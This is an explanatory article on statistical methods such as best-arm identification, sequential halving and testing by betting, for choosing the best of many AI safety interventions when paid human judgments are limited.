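# Choosing among many AI safety interventions when human judgments are scarce

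## What is being chosen, and how much does one judgment tell?

Since the mid-twentieth century, statisticians have studied how to pick the best of several alternatives when every measurement is noisy. In statistics and operations research, this problem is called *ranking and selection*. Machine-learning researchers call it *best-arm identification*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, where each alternative is an arm with an unknown average payout and each measurement is one pull. AI safety teams face the same problem when they have several ways to make a model behave better, can adopt only one, and must pay people to read each version's outputs.

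Suppose a team has 16 candidates, money for 1,600 judgments, and judges who grade outputs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A *candidate* is one intervention or model variant, such as a system prompt, a fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model after extra training) or a steering setting (how hard to push the model's internal activations in some direction while it runs). A *judgment* is one paid answer from a human about one output or one pair of outputs. An even split gives each candidate 100 judgments. Whether that is enough depends on how much the candidates differ and how reliable the judges are.

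### Who judges, and how far they agree

In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat prompt templates, reasoning-depth settings, tool access and the underlying language model as configurations to choose among. Their example prices are $0.01 for a score from a model judge (a language model that grades outputs, possibly with bias) and $0.20 for a human review. They argue that relying on human review alone becomes infeasible when comparing hundreds of configurations.

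Safety research reached that scale in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, among them deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour, produced 1,601 methods, roughly 150 for each failure. The researchers say this was far too many for a person to inspect by rerunning them, so they used automated benchmarks to rank the methods. Each method also came with a short write-up so that people could read what it was. Giving every method the 100 human judgments of the running example would have taken about 160,000 judgments. At two minutes each, and at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human experts for ideas, those judgments would have cost $800,000.

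When humans do all the judging, comparisons tend to be small. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, slightly more than the running example's budget, to compare a new version of GPT-5 with a few earlier models. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) had five psychologists annotate 662 transcripts to compare two models with and without one safety layer. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators graded three variants of each model on 30 prompts. Presumably, the price of review kept these numbers down.

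The judges also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded the same 360 responses with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from the responses rather than the graders, was between 0.09 and 0.30. On some items, two psychiatrists' average grades differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Through interviews, the researchers traced much of this disagreement to settled differences in clinical outlook, which more grades from the same three people would not average out. The clinicians in OpenAI's review did better on a simpler question, agreeing 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable.

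### Pass or fail, grade, comparison

The simplest judgment is *pass or fail*, which records whether an output is harmful. Each candidate has one unknown number, its harm rate, and each judgment is a coin flip that comes up harmful with that probability. A *grade* places an output in one of a few ordered categories. Each candidate then has a distribution of grades, and the team has to decide which feature of that distribution to use as the measure of quality. The usual choice is the average, which is disputed because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A team can also convert grades to pass or fail, for instance by counting 1 and 2 as harmful.

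A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs is better. *A Survey of Preference-based Online Learning with Bandit Algorithms* (Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, 2014) describes this setting with a table of win probabilities, one for each pair of candidates. A candidate beats another if it wins more than half the time, and the closer the win probability is to one half, the harder the pair is to separate. Ties need a convention, such as giving each side half a point.

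Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, so 1,600 comparisons come to about 13 per pair. It helps to assume some structure. The most common assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each candidate i a quality score θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in quality. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.41 gives 60%, and a difference of 1.1 gives 75%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so 15 numbers are enough to determine all 120 pairwise probabilities. The model also implies that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to one, or 69%. Real judges may not follow this rule. They can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the model is wrong.

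### What counts as a good choice

Each candidate i has a true quality μᵢ, such as its average grade or its share of harmless outputs, and the best candidate has quality μ*. The *gap* of candidate i is μ* − μᵢ. When the trial ends, the team commits to a candidate J. Two standard measures of that decision are the *error probability*, which is the chance that J is not the best, and *simple regret*, μ* − E[μ_J], which is how much worse J is than the best candidate on average.

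Error probability and simple regret can rank procedures differently. Suppose one procedure picks the second-best intervention 40% of the time, and that intervention's harm rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the best one's. The procedure's error probability is 40% and its simple regret is 0.04 points. Another procedure errs only 5% of the time, but then it picks an intervention whose harm rate is 20 points higher than the best one's, so its simple regret is one point. Most safety teams would prefer the first procedure.

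In the running example, the team has a *fixed budget* of judgments and aims for the smallest chance of a wrong choice (or the smallest simple regret). Under *fixed confidence*, the team sets the allowed chance of error, often written δ, and aims to use as few judgments as possible. But if two candidates are almost equal, no finite number of judgments can reliably separate them. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) credits the standard fix to Robert Bechhofer, who in 1954 introduced an *indifference zone*, the smallest difference worth detecting. The error guarantee then applies only when the best candidate leads all others by at least that much. The review reports cases where the lead is smaller and such a procedure doesn't reliably pick even a near-best candidate. A team that wants a near-best candidate whatever the true qualities therefore needs a procedure with that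 specific guarantee.

Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, object to both formulations. They ask whether the tolerated error should be the same when an observation costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000, and propose minimizing the cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice. This calculation also determines the right budget. However, the team must put harm and reviewers' wages on the same scale, which is easier for a factory simulation than for a model that talks to people in crisis.

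The best-known bandit algorithms have a different aim, which is to collect as much reward as possible *during* the trial. A website that tests advertisements, for example, loses money each time it shows a poor one. Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues (2023) contrast the two aims in *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification*. *Cumulative regret* adds up the gap of every arm pulled during the trial, whereas simple regret counts only the gap of the final recommendation. For the safety team, judging a terrible candidate uses no more resources than judging an excellent one, and a harmful output in a test harms no user.

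Maximizing reward during the trials and choosing the best arm at the end call for different procedures. Over T pulls, a good reward-maximizing rule gives the inferior arms only about log T pulls. This leaves the runner-up poorly measured, so the chance of confusing it with the best arm falls only as a power of T. A rule designed for the final choice can make that chance fall exponentially in T. Cumulative regret still matters if the judgments come from live users, as it does in a clinical trial, where patients in the weaker arm receive worse treatment.

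### How many judgments a small difference needs

Suppose one candidate produces harmful outputs 10% of the time and another 8%. The team wants a test with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference if the two rates are equal (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

With n judgments of each candidate, the observed difference in harm rates has a standard error of √(V/n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). The test declares a difference when the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives

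n = 7.85 × V / (gap)².

Here V = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1636 and the gap is 0.02, so n is about 3,200. Evaluating sixteen candidates takes about 51,000 judgments, 32 times the budget. The gap is squared in the formula because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many judgments.

| Harm rates | Gap | Judgments per candidate | Judgments for 16 candidates |
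|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6% | 4 points | 720 | 11,500 |
| 10% and 8% | 2 points | 3,200 | 51,000 |
| 10% and 9% | 1 point | 13,500 | 216,000 |
| 10% and 9.5% | 0.5 points | 55,000 | 884,000 |

Even these figures are too low for a team that wants to declare a winner among 16 candidates, because they assume a single test. A standard correction for testing the best candidate against each of the other 15 raises the 3,200 figure to about 5,800.

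A single judgment provides little information because both candidates produce mostly harmless outputs. Suppose a team is unsure whether a candidate's harm rate is 8% or 10%. One harmless output multiplies the odds in favour of 8% by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.02. One harmful output multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by 1.25, but harmful outputs are rare.

Judges' errors increase the number of judgments needed. Suppose that there is a right answer and that each judge independently gets it wrong 13% of the time, in either direction. Two such judges would agree about 77% of the time, the top of the range in OpenAI's review. The 10% and 8% would then look like roughly 20.4% and 18.9%. Because the gap is smaller and the noise is greater, the requirement rises from 3,200 judgments per candidate to more than 11,000. The assumption that errors are independent is optimistic, given what Jafari and colleagues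 found about the causes of disagreement.

Large effects take fewer judgments to detect. By the formula, 100 judgments each are enough to distinguish a harm rate of 10% from one of about 25%. The safety layer that Areias and colleagues tested raised the estimated share of proper responses to a risk from 28% to 88% in one model, a difference that a few dozen judgments would reveal. In the other model, the share rose by 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 50. The study had hundreds of transcripts, so much of that width probably comes from differences among the five annotators, which the statistical model allowed for.

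The team in the running example has to choose something, though, and it can choose the candidate with the lowest observed harm rate without a significance test. If two candidates have harm rates of 10% and 8%, this picks the better one about 69% of the time with 100 judgments each, and 80% of the time with 290 each. Choosing among 16 candidates is much harder. If 15 have a harm rate of 10% and one has 8%, an even split of 1,600 judgments finds the best one about 17% of the time, compared with 6% for a random guess. The error probability is therefore 83%. The simple regret is about 1.7 percentage points, which the team may or may not find acceptable.

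### From ranking and selection to best-arm identification

Splitting judgments evenly wastes many of them on plainly bad candidates, and the field's early work was largely about avoiding that. In the 1940s, agricultural and medical researchers commonly tested whether several grains or drugs were equally good. If they weren't, the researchers still had to find out which was best, a problem that Hong and colleagues trace to a 1949 paper by Edward Paulson. Experiments took months and ran in batches, so most early procedures sampled in a few large stages.

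*A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean* (Paulson, 1964) gave procedures that drop inferior alternatives while the experiment is still running. For normally distributed measurements, they have at least a chosen probability of finding the largest mean, provided that it leads by a specified amount. Paulson's later *Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* extended the idea to pass-or-fail outcomes, and its simulations indicated a substantial saving.

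Computer scientists studied the problem using multi-armed bandits. In *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2002) asked how many pulls it takes to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm within ε of the best. Pulling all n arms equally often takes on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) pulls. They showed that on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) pulls are enough.

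The longer version, *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006), also analyses a method that discards arms one by one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of judgments it needs is the sum of 1/(gap)² over the inferior arms, so ruling out a clearly bad candidate takes few judgments and ruling out a close rival takes many. Such guarantees require more judgments because they hold whatever the true rates are. By the constants in the paper's proof for equal sampling, 16 candidates with ε of two points and δ of 5% need about 32,000 judgments each, ten times the figure from the power calculation.

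The name "best-arm identification" came into use later, around 2010. Hong and colleagues point out that the two literatures still start from different assumptions. Ranking and selection typically assumes that measurements are normally distributed with unknown variance, while bandit theory assumes that they are bounded, or at least that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Pass-or-fail judgments and grades from 1 to 5 are bounded.

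## How should a fixed number of judgments be divided among the candidates?

In the simplest plan, *equal division*, the team gives each of the 16 candidates 100 judgments and picks the one with the highest average. The team can request all the judgments from raters on the same day and doesn't have to analyse anything until the end. However, this plan wastes judgments on weak candidates.

How well equal division works depends on how the candidates compare, as two versions of the running example with pass-or-fail judgments show. In the *level* problem, the best candidate passes 50% of the time and the other 15 pass 40% of the time, so every gap is 0.1. In the *close-rival* problem, the best candidate passes 90% of the time, one rival 85%, and the other 14 only 60%. By a normal approximation, equal division chooses wrongly about 39% of the time in the level problem and 14% of the time in the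 close-rival problem, where it gives 1,400 of the 1,600 judgments to the 14 candidates that are far behind.

There is no such waste with only two candidates. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) treats equal division as optimal for two candidates and looks for improvements for three or more.

### Dropping candidates along the way

Their method, *successive rejects*, removes one candidate at a time, so K candidates take K − 1 rounds. In each round the team judges all the remaining candidates equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average over all its judgments so far. The team chooses the last candidate left. In the running example, the first rejection comes after each candidate has received 35 judgments, the second after each remaining candidate has received 37 in total, and the tenth after 79. The last two candidates receive 275 each.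 Because of rounding, 10 of the 1,600 judgments go unused.

Successive rejects sets the lengths of its rounds to limit the chance of dropping the best candidate. If the candidates are ranked from best to worst, Δᵢ is the gap between the best and the i-th best. When j candidates remain, at least one of them must rank j-th or lower, so its gap is at least Δⱼ. The team can drop the best candidate at this point only if its average has fallen below that weaker candidate's. If each has had m judgments, the chance of this is at most exp(−mΔⱼ²). Successive rejects makes m roughly proportional to 1/j, so early rejections rest on fewer judgments per candidate than late ones. Fewer are needed early because some very weak candidate is usually still present to be rejected instead.

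*Sequential halving*, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced, makes fewer and larger cuts. It divides the budget equally among log₂K rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each. Sixteen candidates take four rounds of 400 judgments:

| Round | Candidates | New judgments of each | Total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
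| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

Each finalist ends with 375 judgments, compared with 100 under equal division. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each round ranks the candidates on that round's judgments alone, so the final choice uses only 200 of each finalist's 375 judgments. This makes the mathematics easier, because fresh judgments don't depend on which candidates survived. In practice, a team would normally pool all 375.

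### What the bound for halving proves

For a budget of n judgments with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that halving misses the best candidate is at most

3 log₂K × exp(−n / (8 H₂ log₂K)), where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² among the inferior candidates.

H₂ measures how hard the problem is. It is large if one rival is very close or many candidates are fairly close. In the close-rival problem, H₂ is the larger of 2/0.05² = 800, for the rival, and 16/0.3² = 178, for the last of the weak candidates, so it is 800. The error of equal division depends instead on K divided by the square of the smallest gap, which is 6,400, so elimination should help a great deal. In the level problem both quantities are 1,600, and the theory gives no reason to expect a gain.

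For the level problem, with n = 1,600 and log₂K = 4, the bound is 12 × exp(−1,600/51,200), or 11.6, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound drops below 1 only at about 127,000 judgments and reaches 5% at about 281,000.

Other bounds are less extreme, but none is useful with 1,600 judgments. For the same problem, the bound that Audibert and colleagues proved for successive rejects reaches 5% at about 36,000 judgments, and a sharper bound for halving by Lalitha and colleagues reaches 5% at about 32,000. Equal division is a cruder method, but it needs only about 9,100 by the same kind of calculation because its proof covers just one decision. Ranking methods by their bounds can therefore give the wrong order.

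A team may also accept a candidate that is nearly the best. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) bounds the chance that halving's choice falls short of the best by more than ε. Unlike the bound with H₂, this one still works when the top candidates are tied. With 16 candidates and an ε of 0.1, the bound falls to 5% only after more than a million judgments.

All of these bounds apply to grades from 1 to 5 once the team subtracts 1 and divides by 4. A gap of 0.1 then means 0.4 of a grade. But the guarantee concerns the average of those particular numbers, so if the team decides that a 5 is worth 7, the gaps change, and the best candidate may change too. *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (Zhang and Ong, 2021) eliminates candidates by a quantile of their scores instead of the average, but its proof assumes continuous scores, and grades from 1 to 5 are discrete.

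### How the methods perform

A normal approximation estimates the actual chance of error for the two example problems. The table includes a simple two-round rule: judge each of the 16 candidates 50 times, keep the best four, and judge each of those 200 times. The ranking in each round uses only that round's judgments.

| Rule | Total judgments of each finalist | Error, level problem | Error, close-rival problem |
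|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 100 | 39% | 14% |
| Two rounds | 250 | 29% | 6% |
| Sequential halving | 375 | 30% | 6% |

Pooling the judgments from all rounds lowers the close-rival errors to about 4.5% for two rounds and 2% for halving. So halving helps even in the level problem, where the bounds favour equal division. But when the budget is far too small, halving still usually misses the best candidate. With one candidate at an 8% harm rate and 15 at 10%, it finds the best one a little less than a quarter of the time, up from 17% under equal division.

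Published simulations also show large gains from elimination. In one of Audibert and colleagues' experiments, which closely resembles the level problem (20 candidates, gaps of 0.1 and 2,000 judgments), successive rejects made substantially fewer errors than equal division. Another of their methods, which estimates the problem's difficulty as it goes, beat successive rejects in every experiment they ran, but it has no proven guarantee.

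Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) ran each method 40,000 times on 55 simulated candidates with pass-or-fail outcomes in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*. With 5,000 judgments, halving picked the wrong candidate in 3.2% of runs and successive rejects in 1.3%. (The halving bound for this problem is above 14.) Their own method, *continuous rejects*, can drop a candidate after any judgment once its average is far enough below the others, and the required gap shrinks as the budget is used up. The more aggressive of its two versions was wrong in 0.6% of runs.

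Halving performs worse than successive rejects here, but this doesn't hold in general. Lalitha and colleagues tested a method that, like successive rejects, drops one candidate per round. It did poorly with 128 candidates because it based its early rejections on too few observations.

They were mainly concerned with candidates whose scores vary by different amounts. An intervention whose outputs get a mixture of 1s and 5s needs more judgments than one whose outputs nearly all get a 4. Their variant of halving therefore divides each round's judgments in proportion to the variance of each candidate's scores. In simulations based on a million movie ratings, it had the lowest error for most budgets, and equal division had the highest. The researchers used a statistical model to fill in missing ratings, so the scores weren't literal grades. When the variances are unknown, as they would be for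 a safety team, the guarantee also assumes normally distributed noise and, for 16 candidates, a budget of nearly 6,000 judgments.

### Allocating by a formula

Simulation researchers approached the problem from the other end. They asked how one would divide the budget if the true qualities were already known, and then substituted estimates. The best-known result is *optimal computing budget allocation*, which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published in 2000 for choosing among simulated designs. Write σᵢ for the standard deviation of candidate i's scores and Nᵢ for its number of judgments. For any two inferior candidates i and j,

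Nᵢ / Nⱼ = (σᵢ/Δᵢ)² / (σⱼ/Δⱼ)²,

and the best candidate b gets N_b = σ_b × √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where the sum runs over the inferior candidates.

A candidate with half as large a gap thus gets four times as many judgments. The best candidate gets a large share because every comparison involves it. In the close-rival problem, the formula assigns about 526 judgments to the best candidate, 620 to the rival and 32 to each of the others. The error probability would then be about 1%, compared with 14% if the judgments were divided equally.

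Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, gives the exact theory behind this. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, suppose that the best candidate gets a share ω_b of the budget and candidate j gets ωⱼ. The chance of confusing the two falls exponentially with the budget, at the rate

ω_b ωⱼ / (ω_b + ωⱼ) × Δⱼ²/2.

The smallest of these rates determines how fast the overall error falls, so the ideal split makes all the rates equal. Chen's formula simplifies this split for the case where the best candidate gets far more judgments than any other.

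In practice the team doesn't know the gaps, so it judges every candidate a few times, estimates the averages and variances, spends some more of the budget according to the formula, and repeats. If the best candidate happens to get several poor grades at the start, its estimated gap is large, the formula assigns it few further judgments, and the mistake persists. Even if the shares of judgments eventually converge to the ideal ones, the error may not fall at the ideal rate.

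Coarse judgments can also cause the formula to assign a candidate too few judgments. If a candidate's first ten outputs are all harmless, its estimated variance is zero, so the formula assigns it no more judgments, even though ten harmless outputs are quite compatible with a harm rate of 10%. The team can avoid this by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to every candidate's record, or by setting a minimum number of judgments per candidate.

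### Letting probabilities guide the choice

A Bayesian rule starts with a probability distribution over each candidate's quality and updates it after each batch of judgments, which gives the probability pᵢ that candidate i is the best. *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for earning reward during a trial, assigns the next judgment to candidate i with probability pᵢ. As with other reward-maximizing rules, the runner-up gets too few judgments, because once one candidate has a 95% probability of being the best, it gets 95% of the judgments on average.

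Daniel Russo's *top-two sampling* corrects this. The rule draws a random quality for each candidate from the current distribution and finds the candidate with the highest draw. Half the time, it assigns the next judgment to that candidate. Otherwise, it redraws all the qualities until a different candidate comes first, and assigns the judgment to that one.

Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann proposed *exploration sampling*, a close relative of Thompson sampling, in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (2021). It gives candidate i a share of the next batch of judgments proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the best. If three candidates have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the best, their shares are 44%, 39% and 17%. If only two candidates still have a chance, each gets half, however far ahead one is. The probabilities can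 also come from a model that uses evidence about one candidate to update the estimates for similar ones, such as neighbouring steering settings.

Kasy and Sautmann used the rule in India with Precision Agriculture for Development, an organisation that advises farmers by phone. They compared six ways of enrolling rice farmers, which differed in the time of the call and in whether a text message came first. Of 10,000 phone numbers, 3,931 went to the option with the highest completion rate (19.3%), a morning call an hour after a text message. The option with the lowest rate (14.5%) got 366. Equal division would have given each option about 1,667. The final probability that the leading option was the best was still only about 75%, because two others had rates of about 18%. There was no equal-division trial to compare with, so the evidence that the rule chooses better comes from simulations, not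 from the field results.

Kaito Ariu and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample to the original exploration sampling paper's claim that the method's expected regret falls at the best possible rate.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

A team limited to 1,600 judgments has to decide how aggressively to drop candidates before it knows how hard the problem is. If it could keep collecting judgments, it would have the advantage of being able to continue until it had enough evidence, even if the problem turned out to be hard.

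Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that this ignorance has a price. Let H be the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior candidates. Many researchers had expected that some rule could achieve an error of about exp(−n/H) on every problem. Carpentier and Locatelli showed that for any rule there is a problem where the error is at least

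(1/6) × exp(−400 n / (H log K)).

Because of the log K factor, the budget must sometimes grow faster than H. Successive rejects has the same dependence on log K, which is why it is called optimal.

*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) explains that researchers in this field call a rule "optimal" if the exponents in its upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. Here that constant is in the hundreds. With 16 candidates, the theorem also requires a budget of at least about 145,000 judgments. Like the bound for halving, it describes how error scales but gives no usable error rate for 1,600 judgments.

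Goldberger's 2026 result has much smaller constants. It compares every rule with the best fixed split, the one someone who knew the true qualities would choose. With three or more candidates, and for several kinds of judgment including pass-or-fail, no rule matches that split on every problem. With 16 candidates, every rule has some problem where its error falls at most 48% as fast as the best split's, so it needs at least about 2.1 times as many judgments to reach the same very small error.

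The proof starts from one set of candidate qualities and changes it in several ways, each of which makes a different candidate the best. Detecting each change takes many judgments of a different candidate. Judgments used to detect one change can't be used to detect the others, so any rule must do badly on at least one of the changed sets.

In *Open Problem* (2023), Chao Qin asked whether any other rule is never worse than equal division. Goldberger reports two partial answers. For two candidates with pass-or-fail judgments, no rule improves on equal division in every case. For three or more candidates with normally distributed scores of equal variance, Guido Imbens and colleagues constructed an elimination rule in 2025 that does improve on it in every case. Both answers concern how fast the error falls as the budget grows, so they don't settle what happens at 100 judgments per candidate.

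### Batches and slow raters

Under an adaptive rule, what gets judged next depends on earlier results, so each batch has to wait for the one before it. If raters take two days to return a batch, equal division finishes in two days, sequential halving in eight and successive rejects in 30. Continuous rejects, which can drop a candidate after any judgment, would leave most of the raters idle. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) describes a related trade-off, in which several players searching for a good arm in parallel each need more pulls if they communicate less.

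Checking the results once partway through gives much of the benefit of checking more often. In the example problems, two rounds did about as well as halving's four when each round was treated separately. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule performs well on average over many possible problems when the budget is large. Their rule drops a candidate after the first stage if its confidence interval lies wholly below another's. With 1,600 judgments, half of them in the first stage, a candidate would have to trail the leader by more than three grades, out of a possible four, to be dropped. The rule would usually drop no candidates, so a team with this budget would do better to keep a fixed number of candidates after the first stage.

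Late judgments can also bias the cuts. Reviewers may take longer over long or disturbing outputs, so the first judgments to arrive can make a harmful candidate look safe. The team should close a round only when every judgment has arrived. Until then, raters who have finished can start on the next round for any candidate that is already certain to survive.

Raters may also become stricter or more lenient over the weeks. This is less of a problem with elimination rules, because all the survivors have had the same number of judgments in every round, so a shift in strictness affects their averages about equally. Under exploration sampling or optimal computing budget allocation, one candidate may get most of its judgments in the first week and another in the third. The team could then mistake a change in strictness for a difference between the candidates, unless it judges some outputs from every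 serious contender in each batch and compares candidates within batches.

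## When is there enough evidence to stop?

A team that can afford 1,600 judgments doesn't have to use them all. If one candidate is far ahead after 400, the team could stop and save the rest of its money, and if two candidates are still level after 1,600, it might want to buy more judgments. Either way, it has to look at the results before the trial is over. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for this, because their error rates hold only if the sample size was fixed in advance.

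### What repeated looks do to a significance test

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. In each trial, an imaginary school district compared two groups' scores after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, and stopped as soon as the difference was significant at the 5% level. This procedure gave a false positive in 19.5% of trials by the tenth test and 37.6% by the hundredth, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.

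Each time researchers check the results, the difference could cross the stopping threshold by chance. The trial ends the first time this happens, so later results can't correct the mistake. With no limit on the number of checks, researchers will eventually find a difference even if none exists.

Clinical researchers keep repeated looks at the results from raising the error rate by planning the looks in advance and making each test stricter. In Patra and Jha's example of such a *group-sequential* design, a district looks once halfway through and stops if p is below about 0.005. Otherwise it tests again at the end with a threshold of about 0.048, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. This works only if the district keeps to the plan, so a safety team that wants to look whenever a batch of judgments comes back, or that may later get money for more, needs a test that is valid at any time.

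### From Wald's test to betting

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented the first general method for deciding after each observation whether to stop collecting data. Suppose judges compare a candidate's outputs with those of the current model, and the team wants to know whether the candidate wins 50% or 60% of the time. The team starts with the number 1. After each win, it multiplies by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, the ratio of a win's probability under the two hypotheses. After each loss, it multiplies by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The team accepts 60% if the product reaches an upper limit and 50% if it falls to a lower one.

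For a 5% chance of wrongly choosing 60% and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing 50%, Wald's approximate limits are 16 and 0.21. The test takes about 95 comparisons on average if the true rate is 60%, and about 66 if it is 50%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 150.

The same calculation describes a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each comparison, bets 20% of their current wealth at even odds that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. At a 50% win rate, the average multiplier is 1, and at lower win rates it is less than 1. If the candidate is no better than even, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, even if they change the stake after every comparison based on the results so far.

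Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Twenty times the chance of getting there can't exceed the expected wealth, which is at most 1, so the chance is at most 1 in 20. In general, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. A team that accepts a 5% chance of error can therefore check the wealth after every comparison and stop when it reaches 20. Statisticians call this approach *testing by betting*. They call the wealth an *e-process* if, under the hypothesis, its expected value when the gambler stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule.

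If the true win rate is 60% and a fifth of the wealth is staked each time, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201 per comparison. Reaching the required ln 20, or about 3.0, therefore takes about 150 comparisons. Half of trials finish within roughly 115 comparisons, but one in ten takes more than 300. At a true win rate of 75% with half the wealth staked, reaching 20 takes about 23 comparisons.

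The stake matters a great deal, as the approximate number of comparisons needed to reach 20 shows:

| True win rate | 10% staked | 20% staked | 50% staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 | wealth tends to shrink | wealth tends to shrink |
| 60% | 200 | 150 | wealth tends to shrink |
| 75% | 66 | 37 | 23 |

If the true win rate is p, wealth grows fastest with a stake of 2p − 1. The team doesn't know p, but it can adjust the stake as results come in, or divide the initial wealth among several gamblers with different stakes and add up their wealth. With a third of the initial wealth on each stake in the table, a decision at a 60% win rate takes about 190 comparisons instead of 150. A poor choice of stake delays the decision but doesn't raise the error rate.

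A test that lets researchers stop at any time is less likely to detect a real difference by a given sample size than a test planned for that size. At a 60% win rate, the gambler with the ideal stake has reached 20 within 150 comparisons in a little under two-thirds of trials, whereas a one-sided test planned for 150 comparisons detects the difference in 80%. In Patra and Jha's simulation with a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, their e-process detected the effect in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, whereas a test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. When there was no effect, the e-process gave a false positive in 2.2% of trials, less than the permitted 5%, partly because Ville's inequality also covers trials that never end.

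*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies Bayesian stopping rules to language-model evaluations. The posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the team's reason for stopping doesn't change it. Patra and Jha accept this but say that decisions based on the posterior can still have a high false-alarm rate. With a flat prior on the win rate, the posterior probability that the candidate's win rate is above 50% is almost exactly one minus the p-value of a one-sided test. Stopping when that probability first reaches 95% therefore raises the false-alarm rate, just as stopping when p first falls below 0.05 does. A *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another, is safer. If the prior is fixed in advance and the null hypothesis is a win rate of exactly 50%, the Bayes factor against the null is an e-process, and stopping at a threshold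 of 20 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%.

With several candidates, the team can keep a separate wealth for each, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) does for different settings of a model. If there are 16 candidates, raising the threshold from 20 to 320 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Because wealth grows exponentially, this only about doubles the number of comparisons needed, from 150 to 290 for a candidate that wins 60% of the time. But testing 16 such candidates would still take about 4,600 comparisons, and the team would learn only that they beat the current model, not which is best.

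### Intervals that stay valid

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth at one chosen sample size. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, ... such that

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the true value and t the number of judgments so far. The team can look at every interval and stop for any reason, and the chance that even one of them misses the truth is still at most δ.

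An interval for the win rate can be built from imaginary bets. Each possible rate has a gambler who bets against it, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. The interval contains every rate whose gambler has not yet multiplied their starting money by 1/δ. It can miss the true rate only if the gambler betting against that rate reaches this threshold, and the probability of that is at most δ. The method also works for grades from 1 to 5, because the team knows the lowest and highest possible values, though the guarantee again covers only the average of those numbers.

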